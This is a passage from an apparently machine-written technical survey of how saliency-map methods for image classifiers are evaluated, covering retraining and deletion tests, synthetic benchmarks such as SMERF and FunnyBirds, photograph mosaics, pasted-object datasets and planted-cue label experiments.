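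On ImageNet and two smaller datasets, three standard methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) did no better than random deletion. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradient maps, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures something else. The network that ROAR retrains can use parts of the image that the original ignored. For example, if the original recognises gazelles by their horns, a faithful map marks the horns. Once those pixels are removed, the new network can learn to recognise the grass instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. The test therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, not what the original network relies on.

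Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that they were testing a different network. They argued that a large fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the deleted pixels had informed the original one. They also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, generated by

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four inputs carry $z$, while $\mathbf{d}$ spreads the noise $\eta$ over all 16. The team then deleted the 12 inputs without $z$ first, as the worst possible ranking. A linear model that they did not retrain quickly lost accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until only the four informative inputs were left, and the team counted this as a success for ROAR.

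The formula also supports the critics. Because the same noise $\eta$ enters every input, a linear model can use the other 12 inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it from the four that carry $z$. The original model relies on those 12 inputs, so deleting them damages it. The ranking is the worst possible guide to where $z$ enters the data, but not to what the original model uses, so in this case the test without retraining was more faithful to the model.

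### How the shape of the gap affects the score

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task with two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map marks the object, and deleting those pixels leaves a grey hole in its place. The new network can infer the class from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good map appears worthless.

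They describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels and $\tilde{x}$ the image after filling, then

$$I(\tilde{x};C) = I(C;\tilde{x}\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid \tilde{x})$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known. If the fill is plain and occurs nowhere else in the photograph, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

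Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask harder to detect. It uses noisy linear imputation, which sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Some neighbours are missing too, so the method solves for all the deleted pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a smooth patch would also reveal the mask. With this fill, the team found that the two orders of removal gave more consistent rankings and that retraining made no significant difference. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original network, with up to 99% less computation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports ROAD in both orders alongside its plain deletion score.

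ROAD does not remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting random pixels from photographs of 200 bird species, neither of which uses a saliency map. One deletes scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
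|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR, although it contains no information about any network. Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps before running the test. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the score by lowering accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. A likely reason is that averaging the neighbours restores an isolated pixel well but can't restore the middle of a large hole.

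This casts doubt on the two variants that succeeded in Hooker and colleagues' experiment. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these variants tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels all over the image. Some of the variants' advantage may come from deleting compact regions. Song and colleagues did not use ImageNet, so the size of this effect on ImageNet is unknown.

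### Fine-tuning on images with one patch missing

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, accustom a network to missing pixels without letting the saliency method affect the training. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and train an existing network for 30 more rounds, blanking out one randomly chosen patch in half the training images. The position of the blank patch contains no information about the class, and they test all the saliency methods on the same network.

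For the test, they blank out each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. They also add up the saliency in each patch. The score is the rank correlation $r$ between the two lists, averaged over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\big(\langle A_{n,m}\rangle_m,\ \langle S_c(x_n)-S_c(x_n^{(m)})\rangle_m\big)$$

Here $A_{n,m}$ is the total saliency in patch $m$ of image $n$, $S_c$ is the logit, and $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch. The abbreviation stands for "in-domain single-deletion score".

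The fine-tuning worked as intended. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each image, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.94% before fine-tuning to 53.97% after it. Accuracy on intact images also rose slightly. The choice of fill mattered much less after fine-tuning. When they repeated the fine-tuning and the test with other fills, the rankings of the methods correlated with the original ranking at 0.99 for random noise and 0.96 for blur.

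Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random values was the best of 23 methods for an ordinary ResNet-50, but it scored only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network that classifies by adding up evidence from small patches, scored 0.797 with its own built-in map. That map is close to correct by construction, so its high score is some evidence that the test works.

Fine-tuning changes the network, though less than retraining from scratch does. Hesse and colleagues found that the probability ResNet-50 gave the correct class differed by an average of 0.049 before and after fine-tuning. Between ResNet-50 and a different network, VGG-16, the average difference was 0.133. Similar outputs don't guarantee that the network still uses the same features. Hesse and colleagues also found similar Grad-CAM maps before and after, but the strength of that evidence depends on how reliable Grad-CAM is.

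The test is coarse, too. It can't detect errors within a patch, and with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. Since it deletes one patch at a time, it also misses features that the network uses only when others have been removed.

Newer work uses the test largely unchanged. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) applies it to ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 7,189 to 8,285 ImageNet photographs per network. All three designs date from 2020 or earlier, so these results don't show how well saliency methods explain the latest image models.

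### What a good score establishes

The method that ranks first on Hesse and colleagues' test is better than its rivals at predicting which patches of an ImageNet photograph will lower that network's score most when blanked out. No overlap score can support this conclusion, and it holds whether the patches show gazelles or grass. But even the top method's correlation may still be weak, as with the 0.25. The conclusion also applies only to whole patches, not to the colour, texture or outline within them.

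A high score also doesn't always mean that a method reveals something new about the network. A program that blanks out each of the 16 patches and records the fall in the logit would score a perfect 1, because it would be running the test in advance. Methods that measure importance in other ways, such as by gradients, start at a disadvantage.

The same caution applies to the high deletion and insertion scores of Schinagl and colleagues' network. They had to vary the grid of regions during training to stop the network from adapting to one fixed division of the image. A broader test of its faithfulness needs a change that training did not include, such as the white circle in the sunglasses pictures.

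## The case for synthetic datasets with a known answer

Schinagl and colleagues knew that the network used the white circle in the sunglasses pictures, whereas ordinary ImageNet photographs have no feature that is known to be used. Someone who draws the whole image can know whether the network uses each feature in it. Kim and colleagues therefore want saliency methods to succeed on simple artificial images as a step towards success on photographs. They check what the network relies on before they score any map, so they can't mistake unexpected behaviour by the network for a fault in the saliency method.

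### A letter and two boxes

Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter stands for the bat in the baseball example, and the boxes for the glove and the hitter. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

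Kim and colleagues wrote seven rules for labelling these images 0 or 1 and trained a separate network on each. They call a rule simple if the label depends on one object and complex if it depends on several.

| Type | How the rule decides the label | Combinations with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Simple | 0 for A, 1 for B | 8 |
| Complex | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
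| Complex | With the small box: 1 if the large box is there too, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B | 10 |
| Complex | With the large box: 1 if the small box is there too, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B | 10 |
| Complex | With the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| Complex | With the large box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |

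The team then tested each network on 400 or 500 new images of every combination. The networks for the simple rules classified every image correctly. For the complex rules, accuracy was above 95% on most combinations and never below 90%. These results are stronger evidence of what a network relies on than ordinary accuracy is, because many of the combinations differ in only one object. If adding the large box changes the network's answer and swapping A for B does not, the network relies on the box and ignores the letter.

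However, accuracy can't confirm the reference for some combinations under the last four rules in the table, because the reference there depends on how the designer wrote the rule. Suppose the label depends on the boxes when the large box is present and on the letter otherwise. An image with the large box and an A has the label 0. Kim and colleagues count the box as relevant and the letter as irrelevant, because the rule uses the letter only when there is no large box. But the label stays 0 if we remove the box, since an A alone also gives 0, and it stays 0 if we keep the box and change the A to a B. Either object is enough by itself, so a network could give every correct answer without following the steps of the rule in that order.

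### What the saliency maps showed

Kim and colleagues compute relevance mass accuracy twice for each map, using the rule rather than an annotator to determine which objects are relevant. The primary attribution focus level (PAFL) is the share of the saliency on the relevant objects, and the secondary level (SAFL) is the share on the irrelevant ones. A map succeeds if PAFL is above 0.5 and fails outright if SAFL is higher than PAFL.

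The team also computed IoU, which led to the same broad conclusions but can hide mistakes. In one of their examples, every pixel has a saliency of 1 in the relevant object, 0.8 in an irrelevant object, and 0.001 in the background. If the threshold keeps only as many pixels as the relevant object contains, the IoU is a perfect 1. PAFL is 0.75 and SAFL is 0.24, so both scores reflect the saliency on the irrelevant object.

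Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods and variants. Under the simple rules, most had an average PAFL above 0.5. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, and two older gradient-based methods, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. But the scores fell as the number of objects in the image increased, even though the network ignored the extra objects. Only one method, a version of DeepLIFT, succeeded under both simple rules on every combination that had both relevant and irrelevant objects. DeepLIFT traces the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on a baseline back to the pixels.

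The average PAFL fell for every method under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, fell further. Only a variant of LRP succeeded on all the combinations for a complex rule, and it did so only for the rule that requires both boxes.

The results for one rule suggest a reason. Under the rule that uses the letter only when the large box is absent, most methods succeeded on images with the small box and a letter, where the letter decides the label. All of them failed when the large box was present and the letter no longer mattered. A method that always favoured the letter would produce the same pattern. Thirteen of the 15 methods did worst on images with the large box and a B. The gap in the reference doesn't affect this case, because removing the box changes the label from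 0 to 1, while changing the letter doesn't change the label.

Integrated Gradients was among the best methods in the study, yet its maps highlighted essentially every object in the sample images under all seven rules. A user who doesn't know the rule therefore can't recover it from the map.

Grad-CAM's drop under the complex rules may come partly from the networks. Kim and colleagues used three convolutional layers for the simple rules and four for the complex ones, and each layer halves the resolution. After four layers, a 64-pixel image becomes a grid of about 4 by 4 cells, each 16 pixels wide. If a map made from the last layer highlights one cell, the large box can fill at most 100 of that cell's 256 pixels, or 39%. Grad-CAM could then hardly reach 0.5 when the large box was the only relevant object, even if it highlighted the correct cell. This can't be the whole explanation, because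 the methods that the team also tested on two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, all did worse under complex rules there too.

### Baseball stadiums in the background

To make the images more realistic, Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The objects and rules stayed the same, and the new networks were 93% to 99% accurate, but the maps got worse. Every method now had a PAFL far below 0.5 on its worst combination, even under the simple rules. Complex rules still gave lower scores than simple ones. Backgrounds of random noise had also lowered the scores, but by less. The team concludes that scores on black backgrounds are roughly an upper limit for scores on realistic images.

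Two features of the test probably contribute to this fall. The first is that the objects are small. The large box covers only 100 of the 4,096 pixels. If each of its pixels has a saliency of 1 and every other pixel has only 0.025, the box receives half the total. Faint saliency across the rest of the photograph is therefore enough to make a map fail, even though a person would still see at once which object it marks.

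The second is the colour black, because black pixels always score zero with input × gradient and with Integrated Gradients using a black baseline. Unlike plain gradients, these methods can't be marked down for highlighting a black background. They lose this advantage when the background is a stadium photograph, so the first test may have overrated some methods, including some of those that did best on it.

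### Rendered scenes and removable bird parts

Other designers use computer-rendered scenes. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) gave a network pictures of 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface, each with a question about the shapes. The question determines which shapes matter, so the same picture can have different correct maps for different questions. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, with 39,761 simple questions about a single target object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several objects. Arras and colleagues proposed relevance mass accuracy to score saliency maps against the correct ones. A network might use the background in ImageNet pictures, so they made sure that the background in their scenes contains no information.

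Objects other than the target can also be relevant. To answer a question about the colour of the small cube, a network may have to rule out the other shapes, so some saliency on them could be correct. Arras and colleagues assume only that most of the saliency should fall on the target.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset closer to the many-class problem, with 50 invented bird species, 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species combines five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The team drew the 50 species at random from the 2,592 possible combinations. The viewpoint and lighting vary, and unrelated objects appear in the background. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

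With 50 classes, we can no longer work out which parts the network uses from how the images were generated. Among the other 49 species, the number that share a given bird's tail and wings averages about 0.9, and the number that also share its beak averages only 0.23. Three parts are therefore often enough to identify the species, and an accurate network can ignore the other two. Hesse and colleagues can list every sufficient set of parts, but they have to test the network to find out which parts it relies on.

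They do so by rendering each test image again without one of the parts and recording how far the logit of the correct species falls. This deletion test leaves no grey patch, because the renderer draws whatever lies behind the missing part. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so an incomplete bird is not an unfamiliar image. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training treats all of these as equally correct.

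Hesse and colleagues then compute the rank correlation between the saliency inside each part and the measured falls, as they later did with the 16 patches on ImageNet. They rescale the average correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect match.

This score is one of several. In another test, the team keeps only the parts that a map marks as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In a third, they find two species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and check whether the map for each species highlights the pair it shares.

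The study covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet with its built-in map had the best overall score, as it later did on ImageNet patches. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. LIME identified the important parts about as well but was poor at showing how important each one was. Every method in the study was weak at ranking the parts correctly. The order of the methods also changed with the network, for example between RISE and input × gradient, so methods still need to be tested on more than one network even when the answer is known.

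Removing one part at a time can miss a part that matters only when another is gone. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification because most saliency maps also score each region separately.

### From 50 birds to 47 silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, turned these birds into white silhouettes on black. Some of the 50 species had differed only in colour and now looked identical, so the team kept one from each group, which left 47. They could find the duplicates because they had a complete description of every species, which ImageNet lacks for its 1,000 classes.

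They trained the last layers of a ResNet-50 on the silhouettes, and it reached an F1 score of 0.89 (1 is perfect). They measured importance by removing parts and recording this network's response, whether right or wrong, so they argue that its errors don't invalidate the reference. Then they compared six saliency methods with the measured importance, using three scores. Similarity adds up the overlap between the map and the reference, and is 1 when they are identical. AUC measures how well the map separates relevant pixels from random ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The third score measures how much the map and the reference differ as distributions, so lower is better.

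| Method | Similarity | AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last by similarity and first by the other two scores. On a white bird against a black background, its patches separate the bird from the background, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that this separation explains the high AUC. LIME's high AUC therefore does not necessarily mean that it found the right parts of the bird. They give the same reason for the high AUC of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the same kind of patches. The similarity scores hardly distinguish the top three methods, since they differ by 0.002 while the standard deviation across images is about 0.43 for each.

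The silhouettes also complicate the removal of parts. The team removes a part by setting its pixels to black. Removing an eye this way leaves a black hole in the white head, whereas a bird drawn without eyes would have a solid white head. The network's response to the hole may have little to do with eyes.

### Networks that ignore the design

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used the data alone to determine the correct answer. They placed circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have backgrounds from the same source, so the background gives no clue to the class, and the test images use backgrounds the networks hadn't seen. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The team concludes that the networks use the shapes, and takes the pixels of each shape as the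 correct map.

The accuracy shows that the networks use the shapes, since nothing else in the images would help, but they may not use every pixel of them. A network might recognise a triangle by its corners, for example. The benchmark scores a map by its cosine similarity with the shape, so a map that marks a fraction $q$ of the shape evenly and nothing else scores $\sqrt{q}$. If a network uses a tenth of the shape, a perfectly faithful map would therefore score 0.32, while a map of the whole shape would score 1. The background can matter too. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, the network has to use the area inside the outline, where the background shows through. A round object in the crowd could also raise the "circle" score in one picture, even though such objects don't predict the class in general.

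Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, make the general objection that training doesn't force a network to use the features the designer had in mind. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. A saliency method that faithfully marked only the edge objects would have lost points for missing those in the centre.

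SMERF guards against this failure. A network can ignore the central objects and still always be right only if they never change the label by themselves. In SMERF's images, each object that the rule uses changes the label by itself in at least one combination of objects, so a network that ignored it would make mistakes. The check can't show which strokes of the letter the network uses, but PAFL doesn't penalise a map for marking only part of the letter.

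Zhang and colleagues chose a more radical solution and set the network's weights by hand. Their main network finds the colour that covers the most pixels. It first needs a way to recognise a particular whole number. They build this from ReLU, a standard function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

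$$I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, the first function is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The second is therefore 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, $(r,g,b)$, and the network recognises the colour $(R,G,B)$ with

$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

which is 1 if all three values match and 0 otherwise. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the count is the logit for that colour. Every pixel of the colour contributes equally, so the correct map follows from the weights. When the map explains the probability instead of the logit, pixels of rival colours count as negative evidence, because of the softmax. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many parameters as a small trained network of a standard design.

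Integrated Gradients with the usual black baseline failed the test, which requires an F1 score of at least 0.5 for agreement with the correct pixels. It passed when Zhang and colleagues used the true background colour, a nearly black grey (20, 20, 20), as the baseline, which guarantees that background pixels score zero. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the class with evidence against it.

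Zhang and colleagues note that testing a method on one network can refute the claim that it is faithful for every network of a certain kind, but can't prove it. They also acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. The difference can be large, since changing one colour value by a single step out of 255 switches off the colour detector. Gradient-based methods may have trouble with such abrupt functions, and a network trained on photographs is unlikely to respond to colour in that way.

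### Checking the perturbation tests

A known answer also makes it possible to test deletion and insertion. Zhang and colleagues ranked saliency methods by agreement with the correct pixels, then compared that ranking with the rankings from insertion and deletion. The correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then rewired the network so that colours it was not designed for produced unpredictable outputs, to imitate how a trained network responds to unfamiliar images. The correlations fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. This supports the worry that such tests are distorted because altered images are unfamiliar to the network. However, the researchers chose how the network would misbehave, so the effect on ImageNet could be much larger or smaller.

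Domeniconi and colleagues built their dataset mainly for this purpose. For ten saliency methods, they compared several scores with the maps' cosine similarity to the shapes. Average Drop had the weakest correlation with this similarity. This popular score dims the image according to the map and records how far the class probability falls. It is also easy for an uninformative map to do well on it. On ImageNet, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well as real saliency maps on Average Drop, but scored low on ROAD.

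The strongest correlation was for ARCC, a score that the team designed by combining ROAD with two others:

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is high if the map stays the same after the tester dims the rest of the image, and complexity is the amount of the image that the map highlights. ARCC therefore rewards compact maps, which suits a dataset that includes many very small shapes. On FunnyBirds, where the reference comes from removing parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. The case for preferring ROAD to Average Drop is stronger because it holds on both datasets.

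### From artificial images to photographs

Many researchers object that a saliency method's success on coloured shapes is weak evidence that it will work on ImageNet, and the designers of these benchmarks largely agree. Hesse and colleagues recommend using natural images as well, Domeniconi and colleagues say their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

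Besides being less realistic than natural images, SMERF's images give each feature its own place, so a map can identify a feature by marking its location. A gazelle's colour, texture and outline share many pixels, so a method's success with separate boxes doesn't show that it could distinguish these overlapping features.

The evidence on backgrounds is mixed. Using stadium photographs as backgrounds lowered the scores in SMERF, while Hesse and colleagues report that real backgrounds and textured parts left their FunnyBirds results largely unaffected, because the networks learned to ignore them. Differences in scoring may explain much of the disagreement. SMERF's PAFL score counts all the saliency that falls on the background, whereas the rank correlation in FunnyBirds uses only the saliency inside the five parts, so saliency elsewhere in the image can't lower it. Neither result shows how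 a method would perform on a thousand classes whose backgrounds contain clues to the class.

Defenders of synthetic tests can reply that failure is more informative than success, since a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to solve a hard one. This argument is persuasive only if the synthetic problem is easier for that method. Grad-CAM may fail on a box smaller than one cell of its grid and still do well on a gazelle that fills half the photograph. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse methods did badly on completeness partly because the bird parts are small.

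The cause of a failure therefore matters more than the score. Integrated Gradients gives zero to any pixel that matches its baseline. This follows from the formula, so it applies to every photograph and every network. No such explanation accounts for saliency maps that highlight a letter more than the box that decides the label. The cause could be the shapes, the small networks or the methods themselves. Testing whether this also happens in photographs requires photographs in which the tester knows at least one feature that the network uses.

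## The case for building a known answer into natural images

A tester who works with photographs may only need to know that the network can't have used one part of a picture, or that it must have used another. On the fourth view, the tester rearranges photographs, relabels them or adds something to them until one such fact is certain, and then checks saliency maps against it. The altered photographs keep the clutter and texture that wholly synthetic images lack, but most of the correct map remains unknown.

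### Mosaics of four photographs

The simplest arrangement joins four photographs in a two-by-two grid. If a network can distinguish tabby cats from sports cars, its evidence for "tabby" should lie in the photographs of tabbies, so a saliency map for "tabby" should highlight those photographs. Nobody has to outline the objects, and the test works for any class with labelled photographs, including all 1,000 in ImageNet.

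Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) tested eight saliency methods this way in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, using the Focus score that Arias-Duart and colleagues had proposed. Each mosaic contains two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, in random positions. Focus is the share of the positive saliency that falls on the two target photographs. This is the same as relevance mass accuracy with those two whole photographs as the mask. Because the target photographs fill half of the mosaic, a map that ignores the content scores 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the objects.

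The team began with two pairs of classes whose results they could predict. Tabbies and sports cars share almost no features, so scores should be high. Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs and Bernese Mountain Dogs look alike to most people, so scores should be close to 0.5. The team made 100 mosaics for each class in these pairs, then used 10,000 mosaics covering all of ImageNet, ten for each class. As expected, scores were highest for the tabbies and cars, lowest for the dogs, and in between for ImageNet.

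They also computed Krippendorff's alpha to see whether different mosaics ranked the methods in the same order:

| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby and sports car | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Tomsett and colleagues found a value of at most 0.48 for deletion, though with other methods and much smaller images. With ResNet-50, the ranking on one ImageNet mosaic is therefore a fairly good guide to the ranking on another, but it is a worse guide to the ranking with a different network. LIME had the highest average score with ResNet-50, but with VGG-11 it came fifth and Grad-CAM came first.

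The low scores for the dogs are hard to interpret, because if the network finds evidence for one breed in features that both breeds share, a faithful map marks all four photographs and scores about 0.5. Fresz and colleagues accept that their assumption probably fails for such classes. On the dogs, the scores of some methods, especially Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP, rose and fell together from one mosaic to the next, as one would expect if the network had found evidence in photographs of the other breed. On the tabbies and cars, most correlations between methods were near zero and none reached 0.6. Different methods failed on different mosaics, which suggests faults in the methods.

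Some methods also assign negative saliency, which should fall on the photographs of other classes. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own saliency maps, scored well on Focus but gave almost no negative saliency. On the ImageNet mosaics with ResNet-50, on average, at most 60% of any method's saliency on the other photographs was negative. No method did well on every metric, and their ranking depended on the metric.

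A perfect Focus score is also easy to achieve, because the mosaic shows which photograph is the right one but not which part of it. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map that marks a single pixel in a target photograph scores 1. If every tabby in the collection sat on the same kind of sofa and the network had learned to recognise the sofa, a map of the sofa would score 1, but so would an unfaithful map of the cat.

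### Cutting the photographs off from one another

In an ordinary mosaic, all four photographs can affect every class score, because the network processes the grid as one image. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) give an example with two similar dogs in opposite corners. The network classifies each dog correctly on its own, but the score for one dog in the grid also depends on the other, even though they used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. A map that correctly marks both dogs loses points in this case.

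Their solution, DiFull, changes the network so that each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores. Each head's scores then can't depend on the other three photographs, so any saliency on those three is an error, whichever features the network uses. The team also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner to detect methods that mark features typical of the class even where the score doesn't depend on them.

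Grad-CAM marked both photographs. It gives each feature a single weight for the whole grid, so if a feature matters in the top left corner, Grad-CAM also highlights it in the bottom right. RISE made errors because its random masks hide parts of several photographs at once, and pixels that share a mask share credit for the score. Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph leaves the score unchanged.

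Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients had almost perfect scores on DiFull, but this is weak evidence for them. The derivative of a class score with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so any method that averages or multiplies such derivatives gives that pixel zero. On ordinary mosaics of four different classes, the same methods placed positive saliency almost as often outside the target photograph as inside it. DiFull can prove that a map is wrong but can't show that it is right, because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows which pixels matter within the connected photograph.

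The mosaics also exposed an unfair comparison between Grad-CAM, which normally explains only the last layers of a network, and Integrated Gradients, which traces the score back to the pixels. When the team applied both to the same late layer, the two methods did about equally well. Blurring the pixel maps of Integrated Gradients also improved them, and with the widest blur they beat Grad-CAM on VGG-11. Song and colleagues' results with ROAR are a reason to distrust gains from blurring, but this gain has a plausible explanation. The mosaic score counts only positive saliency, and blurring lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel, which leaves something closer to the net contribution of each region.

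### Objects pasted into scenes

A mosaic can't show whether a network uses an object or its surroundings, because it keeps the two together. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, separated them. For their dataset, BAM, they cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so the object gives no clue to the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same pictures, and then checked what each network needed:

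| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. The results don't show exactly how much saliency a dog should receive, but they do show that the dog matters more to the object network than to the scene network. Yang and Kim therefore compare the two maps of the same picture. Their model contrast score is

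$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

where $G$ is the average saliency on the object's pixels, $f_o$ is the object network and $f_s$ is the scene network. A method that neatly outlines the dog for both networks scores zero, however convincing its maps look. Among the methods that score pixels, Grad-CAM had the highest contrast.

A second comparison uses only the scene network, which does slightly better without the pasted object. The object should therefore receive less saliency than the piece of scene it covers. Random maps pass this test about half the time. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best, although plain gradients had shown little contrast between the two networks.

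In a third test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene left all the class scores nearly unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave that region much more saliency once the dog was added, in over 80% of the images. The researchers count this as an error, but unchanged scores don't prove that every pixel of the dog is irrelevant, because some may raise a score while others lower it by the same amount.

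Yang and Kim also tried to vary a feature's importance by degrees. They pasted dogs into every picture of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies the scene if only one class has dogs, but is useless if all ten do. When they removed the dogs from the test pictures of bamboo forests, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points if up to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points if seven or more did. This looks more like a single drop between six and seven classes than the general decline in importance they describe. The experiment therefore supports a distinction between dogs that matter and dogs that don't, but gives little support for a finer scale.

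Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that such checks, like deletion, test the network on unfamiliar pictures, and note that a dog-shaped hole in a scene is good evidence of a dog. The designers of another dataset of dogs and birds, where each animal always had its own type of background, assumed that the network used only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, and it was highly accurate from the animal alone, the background alone, and both together, which undermines that assumption.

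### Labels that only the planted cue can explain

To force a network to use a cue, Zhou and colleagues made everything else in the picture uninformative. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and swapped it otherwise. With $r=0.5$ the labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original photograph predicts them. They then added a cue, such as a watermark, to every picture with one of the new labels and left the rest alone. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

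$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

which is 50% for coin tosses. With 200 test images, the chance of such a network getting 95% right by luck is below $10^{-40}$. Any network that does so must be using the cue.

The team used five cues that might appear in a real collection of photographs by accident: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of random noise. Because a network can also infer a label from the absence of a watermark, the reference region includes every place where a watermark could have appeared, even in pictures without one.

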